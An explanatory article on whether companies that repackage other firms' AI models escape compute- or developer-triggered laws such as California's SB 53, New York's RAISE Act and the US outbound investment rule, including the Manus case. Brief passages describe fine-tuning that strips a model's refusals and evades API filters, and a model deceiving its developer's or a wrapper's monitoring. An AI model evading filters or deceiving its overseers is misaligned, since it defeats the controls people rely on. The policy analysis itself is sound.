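# Can Wrapper Services Evade AI Rules Based on Developer Status or Training Compute?

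## Model developers, wrapper services and what makes an AI rule apply

A wrapper service is a product that gives users access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model that another company trained. It usually carries the wrapper company's own name, and that company may or may not have altered the model. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States wrote many of their rules for advanced AI with the companies that train models in mind, and some of those rules apply only above a set amount of training computation or a set company size. A wrapper company might therefore sell the abilities of a closely regulated model and owe few or none of the duties that come with it. Its duties depend on what it did to the model and on which fact lawmakers chose to determine whether a rule applies.

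### From training run to product

The company that trains the original model is the upstream developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the developer's work in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and a training algorithm gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what output it gives for a given input. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer then refines the model, partly by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model, usually on far less data) and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most companies with an idea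 for an AI product start from somebody else's model.

Wrapper companies can reach a model in two ways. The first is an application programming interface (API), through which the company's software sends requests over the internet to a model on the upstream developer's computers. The developer can therefore monitor the traffic and cut a customer off. The second is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or "weights", anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and people who download it can more easily remove its safeguards and run it without outside monitoring. Hosting companies combine the two routes by downloading open-weight models and selling API access to them.

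A model on its own is not yet a product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. OpenAI makes both, whereas a wrapper company makes the system and sometimes also changes the model.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has covered. Chip speed, measured in operations per second, is a separate quantity. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or regulators presume that it applies.

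Nobody has to count the operations one by one. For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission (2025) gives this approximation in its guidelines for companies that supply general-purpose models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model computes its output, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to correct the parameter. The Commission's own example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

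6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is a small model by current standards. It would take about 130 such training runs to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes a model is among the most capable.

Developers can also work from their hardware records, multiplying the number of chips by the time in use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method and tolerates an error of 30%. The total also depends partly on which computation the law counts. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act counts all computation meant to enhance the model before deployment, including fine-tuning but not safety testing. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts.

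### Six kinds of repackaging

Wrapper companies do very different things to the models they sell. The six kinds below run from the least change to the most.

1. A reseller or router passes requests on to a model and returns the answers unchanged. For example, the hosting company Fireworks AI gave the software company Cursor access to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.
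2. An interface adds its own design and its own standing instructions, which the wrapper company places in front of every user's message. An example would be a shop's customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, with instructions to discuss only orders and returns.
3. An agent adds scaffolding: software around a model, such as tools, memory and repeated calls, that extends what it can do without further training. Cursor's coding tool is an example when it runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on which the company depends even as it competes with them, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026).
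4. A lightly fine-tuned open-weight model is a downloaded model plus a little further training for some purpose. A medical software company might, for example, train one further on a collection of radiological images.
5. A heavily retrained open-weight model starts from downloaded parameters but owes most of its training to the wrapper company. Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 began as Kimi K2.5, and 85% of its compute went into additional training, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*.
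6. A distilled model is a new model that learned from another one's outputs; distillation means training a "student" model on what a "teacher" model produces, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own large model R1 as the teacher for smaller ones, and a wrapper company could do it with a teacher that belongs to someone else.

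These kinds are ordered by distance from the original model, not by danger, and only roughly by computation. Resellers, interfaces and agents (kinds 1 to 3) add no training compute, though an agent may do much that the model alone could not. Light fine-tuning adds very little. If a company fine-tunes the 3.8-billion-parameter model from the example above on 10 million tokens, the same formula gives about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 330,000 of the original training compute.

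For Composer 2.5, by contrast, Cursor took Kimi's weights, trained them further on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its own coding software, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes. If Cursor used 85% of the total compute and Moonshot used the remaining 15%, Cursor used nearly six times as much as Moonshot. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can reduce the compute a developer needs. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one.

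One company can also appear in several places on the list, as Cursor does, and customers can learn little from a product's name about which kind it is. Cursor confirmed the origin of the earlier Composer 2 only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

Whether these companies are "developers" depends on the definition. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the word to any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which includes the shop if it built its own chatbot. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses a narrower sense. Its downstream developers modify another company's model by fine-tuning, scaffolding or other techniques, and it excludes companies that use a model as it is. Under that definition,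 a company that builds an agent around a model is a downstream developer, but one that only adds an interface is not. A statute can define the term differently again, so a company known in the industry as an AI developer may not be one under a particular law.

### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact that brings a model, a company or a product under a rule. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts proposals for regulating the most advanced AI by whether the trigger is a feature of the model, the company or the use.

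Model-based rules usually apply according to training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

Whether a developer-based rule applies depends on the company's characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour this approach, and their sample wording covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The test could instead be revenue or home country.

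A use-based rule applies to an AI system because of what the system does, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Texas House Bill 1709, which legislators considered in early 2025, would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to things like banking, insurance or employment. These duties would have applied to developers, distributors and business users.

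Whether a wrapper company has duties depends on which test the rule uses. For example, a mid-sized company might sell banks a loan-screening tool that sends each application, with instructions on how to assess it, through an API to a very large model that another company trained (kind 2). The wrapper company would have had duties under the Texas bill, because the tool affects who gets a loan, but it would have none under the $1 billion spending test. Under the compute test, the model inside the tool may well be above the threshold, but the safety plan would have been the job of the company that trained it.

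Lawmakers must decide not only what triggers a rule but also who has to act once it is triggered. Even when a compute-based rule does not apply to a wrapper company, it may still apply in full to the upstream developer, whose precautions may also protect the wrapper's customers. The rule leaves a gap only if no one is legally responsible for a risk it was meant to address.

Enacted laws also combine triggers. The California and New York statutes both combine a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of $500 million in annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

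### Why lawmakers chose compute and size

The case for compute starts from the finding that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, in a fairly smooth relationship called a scaling law. They also tend to become more capable in practice, though less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests score answers. Even so, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats compute as a reasonable first guide to a general-purpose model's capability, and therefore its risk.

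Compute has an advantage over most other indicators of risk because developers can estimate it before training begins. They know roughly how many parameters and tokens they plan to use, whereas tests for dangerous abilities have to wait until there is a model to test. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, add that outsiders can check the figure. For example, the company that rents out the chips can potentially confirm how much they were used without seeing any trade secrets. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly explains that legislation uses compute because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

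Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize compute thresholds, but they also point out a further drawback of a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities. If finding such an ability brought a company under the law, the company would have a reason not to look for one.

Compute thresholds are also attractive because compute is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and small companies without a special exemption. According to Rijo, the research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP in June 2025, from just 12 developers. Revenue tests exclude smaller organizations more directly. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the $500 million test as a way to reach "well-resourced frontier developers".

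Experts disagree about whether AI rules should depend mainly on features of the developer or on training compute. The working group that Newsom convened after his veto cautioned against thresholds based on developer features, such as the number of employees, because they might miss important companies, and it thought training compute might be the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, while the list of companies at the frontier changes slowly. The working group's objection seems stronger against headcount than against spending, because a company with few staff can train a very powerful model, but so far it can hardly do so without spending a lot.

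Both tests deliberately exempt most wrapper companies. Williams and colleagues call it sensible to begin with upstream developers, who generally have the money and the means to reduce risks effectively, whereas downstream developers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations. But neither test separates harmless wrappers from harmful ones. An upstream developer may train its model to refuse requests for help in acquiring chemical weapons, and a small company that downloads the model may be able to undo that training. That company can have the same revenue and use the same amount of compute as one that trained the same model to read X-rays.

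## What counts as evading a rule

A wrapper company that has no duties under an AI law has not necessarily evaded it. Lawmakers may have meant to leave the company out, or another company may already be doing what the law requires. Of the four situations to distinguish, only avoidance and concealment involve a company acting to escape the law.

### Four situations

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is a convenient test case. Every developer above its training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with some duties, and the $500 million revenue test determines only which of them have heavier duties.

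Sometimes a rule doesn't cover the wrapper company but does cover the upstream developer. Suppose a ten-person company sells an agent that uses a large frontier developer's model, through an API, to probe customers' networks for weaknesses. The company has no duties under SB 53, even though its tools let the model do things it could not do in a chat window. But the developer has had to assess the model's catastrophic risks, and it controls access through the API. This is roughly how the law's drafters meant it to work.

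Evasion is different from a gap, where nobody has a legal duty to address the risk. Suppose a frontier developer does everything SB 53 requires and then releases its model's weights. A small company downloads them, removes the model's refusals with a little fine-tuning and sells access to the result. The small company has no duties under SB 53 because its own training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Neither company has broken or evaded the law, but the altered model is still on sale.

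Avoidance means lawfully arranging a product or corporate structure so that a rule does not apply. Williams and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical law that bars only upstream developers from training on certain data. A developer could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data, but this would work only if the statute treated parent and subsidiary as separate companies.

Concealment means hiding a fact that would make a rule apply. For example, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) restricts American investment in some Chinese technology companies. Suppose a Chinese startup tells an American investor that it uses other companies' models unchanged, when it actually strips out their safeguards and sells the altered versions. That fact could bring the investment under the rule, yet the legal duty falls on the investor, whom the startup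 has deceived. The Treasury can treat investors as knowing whatever a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have uncovered, and it counts evasive answers as a warning sign. When Cursor launched Composer 2, it did not mention the base model, Kimi, but that omission would be concealment only if some rule depended on the missing fact.

Regulators do not always separate avoidance from concealment. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), licensing and consulting contracts normally fall outside the investment rule, but not if the parties use them "to evade or avoid" it. Under that wording, the rule can cover an arrangement that hides nothing.

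### The argument that wrappers defeat these rules

The case against developer-based and compute-based rules goes like this:

1. The rule applies to whoever trained the model.
2. The wrapper company did not train it.
3. So the rule does not apply to the wrapper company.
4. The wrapper company can create or raise the risk that the rule addresses.
5. So the risk escapes the rule.

SB 53 fits the opening premise well, and its exclusions were deliberate. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators addressed opponents' objections partly by excluding models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The U.S. Treasury Department's investment rule fits the premise badly because its definition of "develop" includes making substantive modifications to someone else's AI model. The department gives removing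 a model's safeguards as an example.

Wrapper companies that resell a model, or build an interface or agent on top of it, did not train it. A company that lightly fine-tunes a model has technically trained it, but too little to matter to any compute threshold. Cursor cannot plausibly claim that someone else trained Composer 2.5.

Even if both premises are true, it follows only that this rule does not apply, and other laws may still apply. Williams and colleagues point out that tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm, places a general duty of reasonable care on everyone, and that EU data protection law covers personal data used in fine-tuning.

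The claim that a wrapper company can raise the risk has the best technical support. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. One is to remove or get around safety features. Researchers have undone the safety training of existing models at fairly low cost while keeping most of their abilities. One team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through the API to act on harmful instructions, evading both the inspection of its training data and the filters on inputs and outputs. Another found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that trains a model to read X-rays might weaken them without noticing. Prompts alone have sometimes overridden the safety controls of leading models. The other way is to make the model more capable, which a company can often do with better tools and prompts and little or no training.

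The risk is probably greater if the original model is very capable, or if its weights are public and the modifier can change more of it. But these examples are mostly demonstrations by researchers. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of real harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is difficult to prove a modification caused a harm, and that journalists report the misuse of an AI system without asking whether anyone had altered the model inside it. Their nearest example is that modified versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion have made deepfakes more realistic, but they do not know whether the deepfakes in the news came from modified models. There is therefore good evidence that a wrapper company could raise the risk, but little evidence about how often this happens.

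None of this is enough for the conclusion, because the upstream developer's duties may still cover the risk.

### Which duties travel with the model

Defenders of developer-based rules can say that a wrapper company sells a model that has already been through the law's requirements. The strength of this argument depends on which legal duty is at issue.

Regulating the developer rather than the wrapper service works best for testing the base model. Under SB 53, as the National Law Review summarises it, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk and use independent evaluators. If a developer finds that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, that finding holds for every product that passes requests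 to the same model unchanged, so interface companies would add little by repeating the tests. The finding is less reliable for agents, because tools can bring out abilities that the bare model did not show. Developers can allow for this by testing with tools attached, and Williams and colleagues note that some already do.

Safeguards are less durable. The developer can enforce them when the company uses an API, though the covert fine-tuning of GPT-4 suggests that it will not catch everything. If the company has downloaded the weights, the developer may have fully met its duty to build safeguards on a version of the model that the wrapper's customers never use.

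Incident reporting has a different weakness, because developers can report only the incidents they discover. SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). If a wrapper company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, it may be the only one to see what went wrong, and it has no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone. Even if the wrapper uses the developer's API, the developer sees the requests and answers but perhaps not what an agent then did on a customer's network.

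The definition of an incident adds to the problem. Mayer Brown (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test

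Harm from a catastrophic risk can happen inside a wrapper's product. But if an open licence allows people to modify the weights, a modification is probably not "unauthorized". And on this wording, a model that deceives the wrapper company's monitoring has not deceived the frontier developer.

The answer fails altogether when no upstream developer has the duty. The original model may be below the compute threshold, or its developer's revenue may be too low for the heavier duties. The developer may also be abroad, as Moonshot is for companies that build on Kimi. California could argue that SB 53 applies to a Chinese developer, but it would have trouble enforcing the law against a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

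### Upstream rules, downstream rules or neither

Williams and colleagues give the fullest treatment of what lawmakers should do when a developer's duties do not pass to the companies that use its model. They write mainly about the EU and the UK, assume that governments will regulate upstream developers, and ask whether companies that modify models should have duties as well. They exclude unmodified use, which they present as a limit on scope. The exclusion fits their concern that modifications can undo precautions taken upstream, since a company that changes nothing leaves those precautions in place. But the line between modified and unmodified use is blurry. Their examples of modification include prompting, so the standing instructions in a customer-service chatbot might count.

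The problem is awkward because there are so many downstream developers, and because knowledge is split between them and the upstream developer. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 within 2023. The downstream company may not know how the model was built or how its own changes have affected it, while the upstream developer cannot foresee every change that somebody might make.

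One option is to regulate downstream developers directly. A regulator could then act against a company that had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the upstream developer. Well-meaning companies would know what to do, and even a light duty to register would help the regulator understand the industry. But the law would cover many more companies, a lot of them small. Some might leave the market, others might ignore the law, and a company with only API access may be unable to fix the problems it finds.

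Regulators could also make upstream developers responsible for what others may do to their models. Developers might have to test how a model behaves after likely modifications, monitor fine-tuning through the API, vet customers or leave a safety margin for later changes. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what several developers say they already do. But the regulator could not act directly against the company that made the harmful change, and developers might protect themselves by banning modifications or storing customers' chats for long periods. Many of the required measures are also impractical once the weights are public.

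The remaining option is to write no new rules, clarify how tort law applies and publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with risks that legislators did not foresee, and it burdens only companies whose products do harm. But victims know little about how a model was built or altered, so they would struggle to prove carelessness, and courts develop tort law slowly. Voluntary guidance can be issued quickly, but companies can easily ignore it.

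If lawmakers regulate downstream companies, they have to choose which ones. Williams and colleagues would ideally include a company only if its changes raise the risk to an unacceptable level and if giving it duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. Nobody can observe this directly, so lawmakers need a proxy that tracks risk well, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many companies. The paper's example proxies measure five different things, and each has a weakness when applied to the wrappers described so far.

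| What the criterion looks at | Example from Williams and colleagues | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The downstream company | It has more than a set number of employees | A handful of people can remove safeguards |
| The modification | The company used more than a set amount of compute for it | Removing safeguards takes very little compute |
| The modified model | The original safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) no longer holds | Somebody has to make a difficult judgement |
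| The original model | Its training compute was above a set amount | Harmless modifications count as much as harmful ones |
| The upstream developer | It permits "significant" modifications | A company that breaks the developer's terms falls outside |

They recommend using all three options, in order. Governments should at least publish guidance. When they regulate upstream developers, they should require those developers to identify which modifications would raise the risk too far and to guard against them where feasible. Meanwhile, governments should investigate whether harms came from modified models, and regulate downstream companies if enough harms did so despite the other measures.

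For that last step, Williams and colleagues sketch a test. A downstream company would have duties only if the original model was already regulated. The company must also have significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or have had another reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. Such a reason might be a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability on tasks in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute, perhaps 10% of the threshold for upstream developers. The company would have to register and show that it had not raised the risk too far or had dealt with the increase. Aviation regulators similarly require a supplementary certificate from a company that fits a new part to an approved aircraft.

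This test would cover a company that strips the refusals from a downloaded frontier model, which a compute criterion alone would miss. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Ten percent of California's threshold is 10^25, more than 160,000 times as much. If the law treats the model itself as regulated, the test could also help when the upstream developer is abroad, because regulators may be able to reach the wrapper company but not the developer.

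Williams and colleagues think the combination would be relatively difficult to game. That seems right for compute and headcount, but less so for the word "knowingly". A company that suspects its fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards would have a reason not to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the same problem in rules triggered by dangerous abilities. Someone who removes safeguards to sell the result to criminals is unlikely to register.

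### Has any company done it?

The closest documented case comes from investment law. Butterfly Effect, a startup founded in China, launched the AI agent Manus in March 2025. The next month, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company, according to The Business Times' *Beijing looms large over Singapore-based Manus’ deal with Meta*. The Treasury's investment rule, which had taken effect that January, requires American investors, among other things, to notify the Treasury if they invest in a Chinese company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations, and it prohibits the investment above 10^25. Even a model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens exceeds the lower threshold.

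Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that several law firms had told Benchmark the rule did not apply to its investment in Manus. Their main reason was that Manus was a "wrapper". It ran on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and did no more than fine-tune some of them. They also concluded that Manus was not technically a Chinese company, because its parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands and its staff worked in several countries. The Treasury still asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the investment and, if not, why not. There seems to be no public record of how the inquiry ended.

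The lawyers' main argument looks sound for an agent that only calls Anthropic's model through an API, which seems to fall outside the rule's definition of "develop". The argument looks doubtful for fine-tuning. The U.S. Treasury Department generally exempts companies that fine-tune a model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use, which suggests that fine-tuning for a commercial product can count as development if the change is substantive. The Cayman address alone doesn't put the company outside the rule, which also covers companies in which Chinese citizens without US citizenship or residency hold at least half of the shares or votes.

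Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, almost immediately after the Treasury's questions, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). A University of Technology Sydney analysis (UTS, 2026) attributes the restructuring to investors' fear of American scrutiny and the founders' hopes of a multi-billion-dollar sale. It reports that only 40 of the 120 employees went to Singapore and that the company laid off the rest. Fortune (2026) treats American scrutiny only as a possible motive. Manus denied that the move had anything to do with access to advanced chips, which it said it did not need because it did not develop language models (Malay Mail, 2025). That denial does not rule out the investment rule as a motive. Singapore also attracts Chinese founders for other reasons, including Western capital and access to American models.

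Manus is thus good evidence that investors and their lawyers rely on wrapper status to place a deal outside an AI rule, but weaker evidence that companies restructure for that purpose. Manus was already a wrapper before the Treasury asked about it, and afterwards it changed its location rather than its wrapper status.

Manus's new location did not protect it from the Chinese government. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion, and in April 2026 the Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal. According to The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups*, analysts took this to mean that China would assert control over strategic technology developed there, wherever the company was later based. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that by August Manus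 had cancelled the sale and was returning to independent operation.

There is no well-known case of a company reorganising itself to stay outside SB 53. This is weak evidence about whether companies would do so, because the law has been in force for less than a year and most wrapper companies are already outside it. A developer that ends a training run just short of 10^26 operations, or adapts a downloaded model instead of training its own, need not tell anyone why. Successful concealment would also leave no public case. The lack of cases does make it less likely that SB 53 has already driven a prominent AI company to a move as drastic as Manus's, since journalists would probably have noticed.

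## Who counts as a developer in American frontier AI laws

Three American states have enacted laws aimed at the companies that train the most advanced models. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws use nearly the same definitions, and most wrapper companies are not developers under any of them. The main doubt is whether a company counts as a developer if it fine-tunes a downloaded model whose original training already exceeded the compute threshold.

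### The definitions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains four definitions that build on one another:

- A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.
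- A frontier developer is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train it.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The words "initiated" and "intends to use" mean that a company can have duties before it finishes a training run. The same words probably cover a company that hires somebody else to do the training.

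Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controller with it. A corporation with $10 billion in revenue therefore can't qualify for the lighter tier by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the affiliate clause applies only to revenue, and California's definitions don't add together the computing power that affiliates use.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced the RAISE Act's original text with definitions that match California's almost word for word. The original text applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the heavier duties now depend on revenue, so fewer companies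 have them. A startup that has raised $2 billion, spent half of it on training and sold almost nothing would no longer count as a large developer.

### Duties in each tier

The table combines the duties in the three laws. The Illinois entries follow the Senate's version of the bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
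|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | The same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | The same, and nothing false about compliance with the company's own safety framework |
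| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risks from the company's internal use of its models | No duty | Send the state a summary, normally every three months |
| Independent audit | No duty | Every year in Illinois |
| Fines for breaking these duties | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones |

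According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, as in the last row, must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the penalty clauses in all three laws name only large frontier developers. California also bars every frontier developer from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers, and a successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees.

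### Why legislators exempted smaller companies

California's legislators explained in the findings at the start of SB 53 that they wanted to follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

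A narrow law was also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The large developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, according to SB 53's findings, so a duty to publish one added relatively little to their work.

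The legislators' phrase combines two characteristics, being small and being behind the frontier, that usually go together among companies that train their own models. They don't always go together among wrapper companies. A ten-person company that sells a modified frontier model is small, but its product may not be behind the frontier.

### The six kinds of repackaging under the state laws

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies are not frontier developers in New York if they only use, deploy, license, host or build applications on other companies' models. The firm expressly applies this to companies that access the model through an API. The conclusion follows from the definition, since none of these companies trains a model, and the same should hold in California and Illinois.

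The table assumes that the original model is above 10^26 operations and that the wrapper company has trained no frontier model of its own.

| Kind of repackaging | Training compute the wrapper company adds | Is the wrapper company a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reseller or router | None | No |
| 2. Interface | None | No |
| 3. Agent | None | No |
| 4. Lightly fine-tuned open-weight model | A tiny fraction of the original | Probably not, but the wording leaves some doubt |
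| 5. Heavily retrained open-weight model | Possibly more than the original | Yes if its own training exceeds 10^26; otherwise probably not |
| 6. Distilled model | All of the student model's training | Only if that training exceeds 10^26, unless the teacher's compute counts too |

A distilled model's compute total probably does not include its teacher's compute. The laws count compute from the original training run and from later changes to "a preceding foundation model", and a student that learned only from another model's answers is not a changed version of that model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) uses the term "distillation loophole" for accounting rules that leave out the teacher's compute. The original RAISE Act had a separate clause for distilled models, but the final text does not.

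New York's law has a loosely drafted penalty clause that could be read to cover companies that host other people's models, though this seems unintended. The state can charge $1,000 a day to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, and the law never defines "large frontier model". But the clause refers to the disclosure that the same section requires, and only large frontier developers have to file one. The Illinois Senate's version has the same wording.

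### What the upstream developer still owes when a wrapper uses its API

Under all three laws, "deploying" a frontier model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Selling API access to a wrapper company counts as deploying the model, so the developer's transparency report is due by the time the developer opens the API.

The developer's duty to report also covers incidents in the wrapper's product, because it applies to any critical safety incident "pertaining to" the developer's frontier models. In New York, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A wrapper company that sees an incident first may report it voluntarily, since all three states must also accept reports from the public.

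The developer's responsibility has limits, especially for agents. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Suppose an agent for testing network security damages a hospital's computers. The model clearly contributed if it found the weakness and wrote the attack, but it probably did not if the wrapper's own scanning software caused the damage and the model only wrote up the results. New York also lets a large frontier developer argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. This argument may help the developer in court, but it gives the wrapper company no safety duties.

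### Fine-tuning a model that is already above the threshold

Suppose a 20-person company downloads an open-weight model that another developer trained using 2 × 10^26 operations. The company fine-tunes the model with another 6 × 10^19 operations and sells access to the result. Is the company now a frontier developer?

The model the company sells is very likely a frontier model, because the computing power total includes the original training run. The company has also arguably "trained" that model, since fine-tuning is a form of training. The remaining condition, about computing power, can be read in two ways.

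On the own-compute reading, only the operations that the company itself used count. The California and New York definitions require a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications. Our company used less than a millionth of that. In its advice on New York's law, Davis Wright Tremaine likewise tells organizations to check whether their own training exceeds, or is intended to exceed, the threshold. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no such clause, but it seems unlikely that legislators dropped it to cover every fine-tuner, however small.

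On the total-compute reading, the original developer's operations also count. The condition refers back to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run plus whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That phrase doesn't require the developer to have made the preceding model. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include warning the public about serious risks from the most advanced systems.

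The own-compute reading seems clearly better in California and New York. The alternative would count computing power that a stranger used, perhaps years earlier, as computing power that "the person has used". It would also treat anyone who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model as a hobby, and keeps it general-purpose, as a frontier developer. The rule about later fine-tuning still has an effect on the own-compute reading, because it stops a company from leaving its own post-training out of the count.

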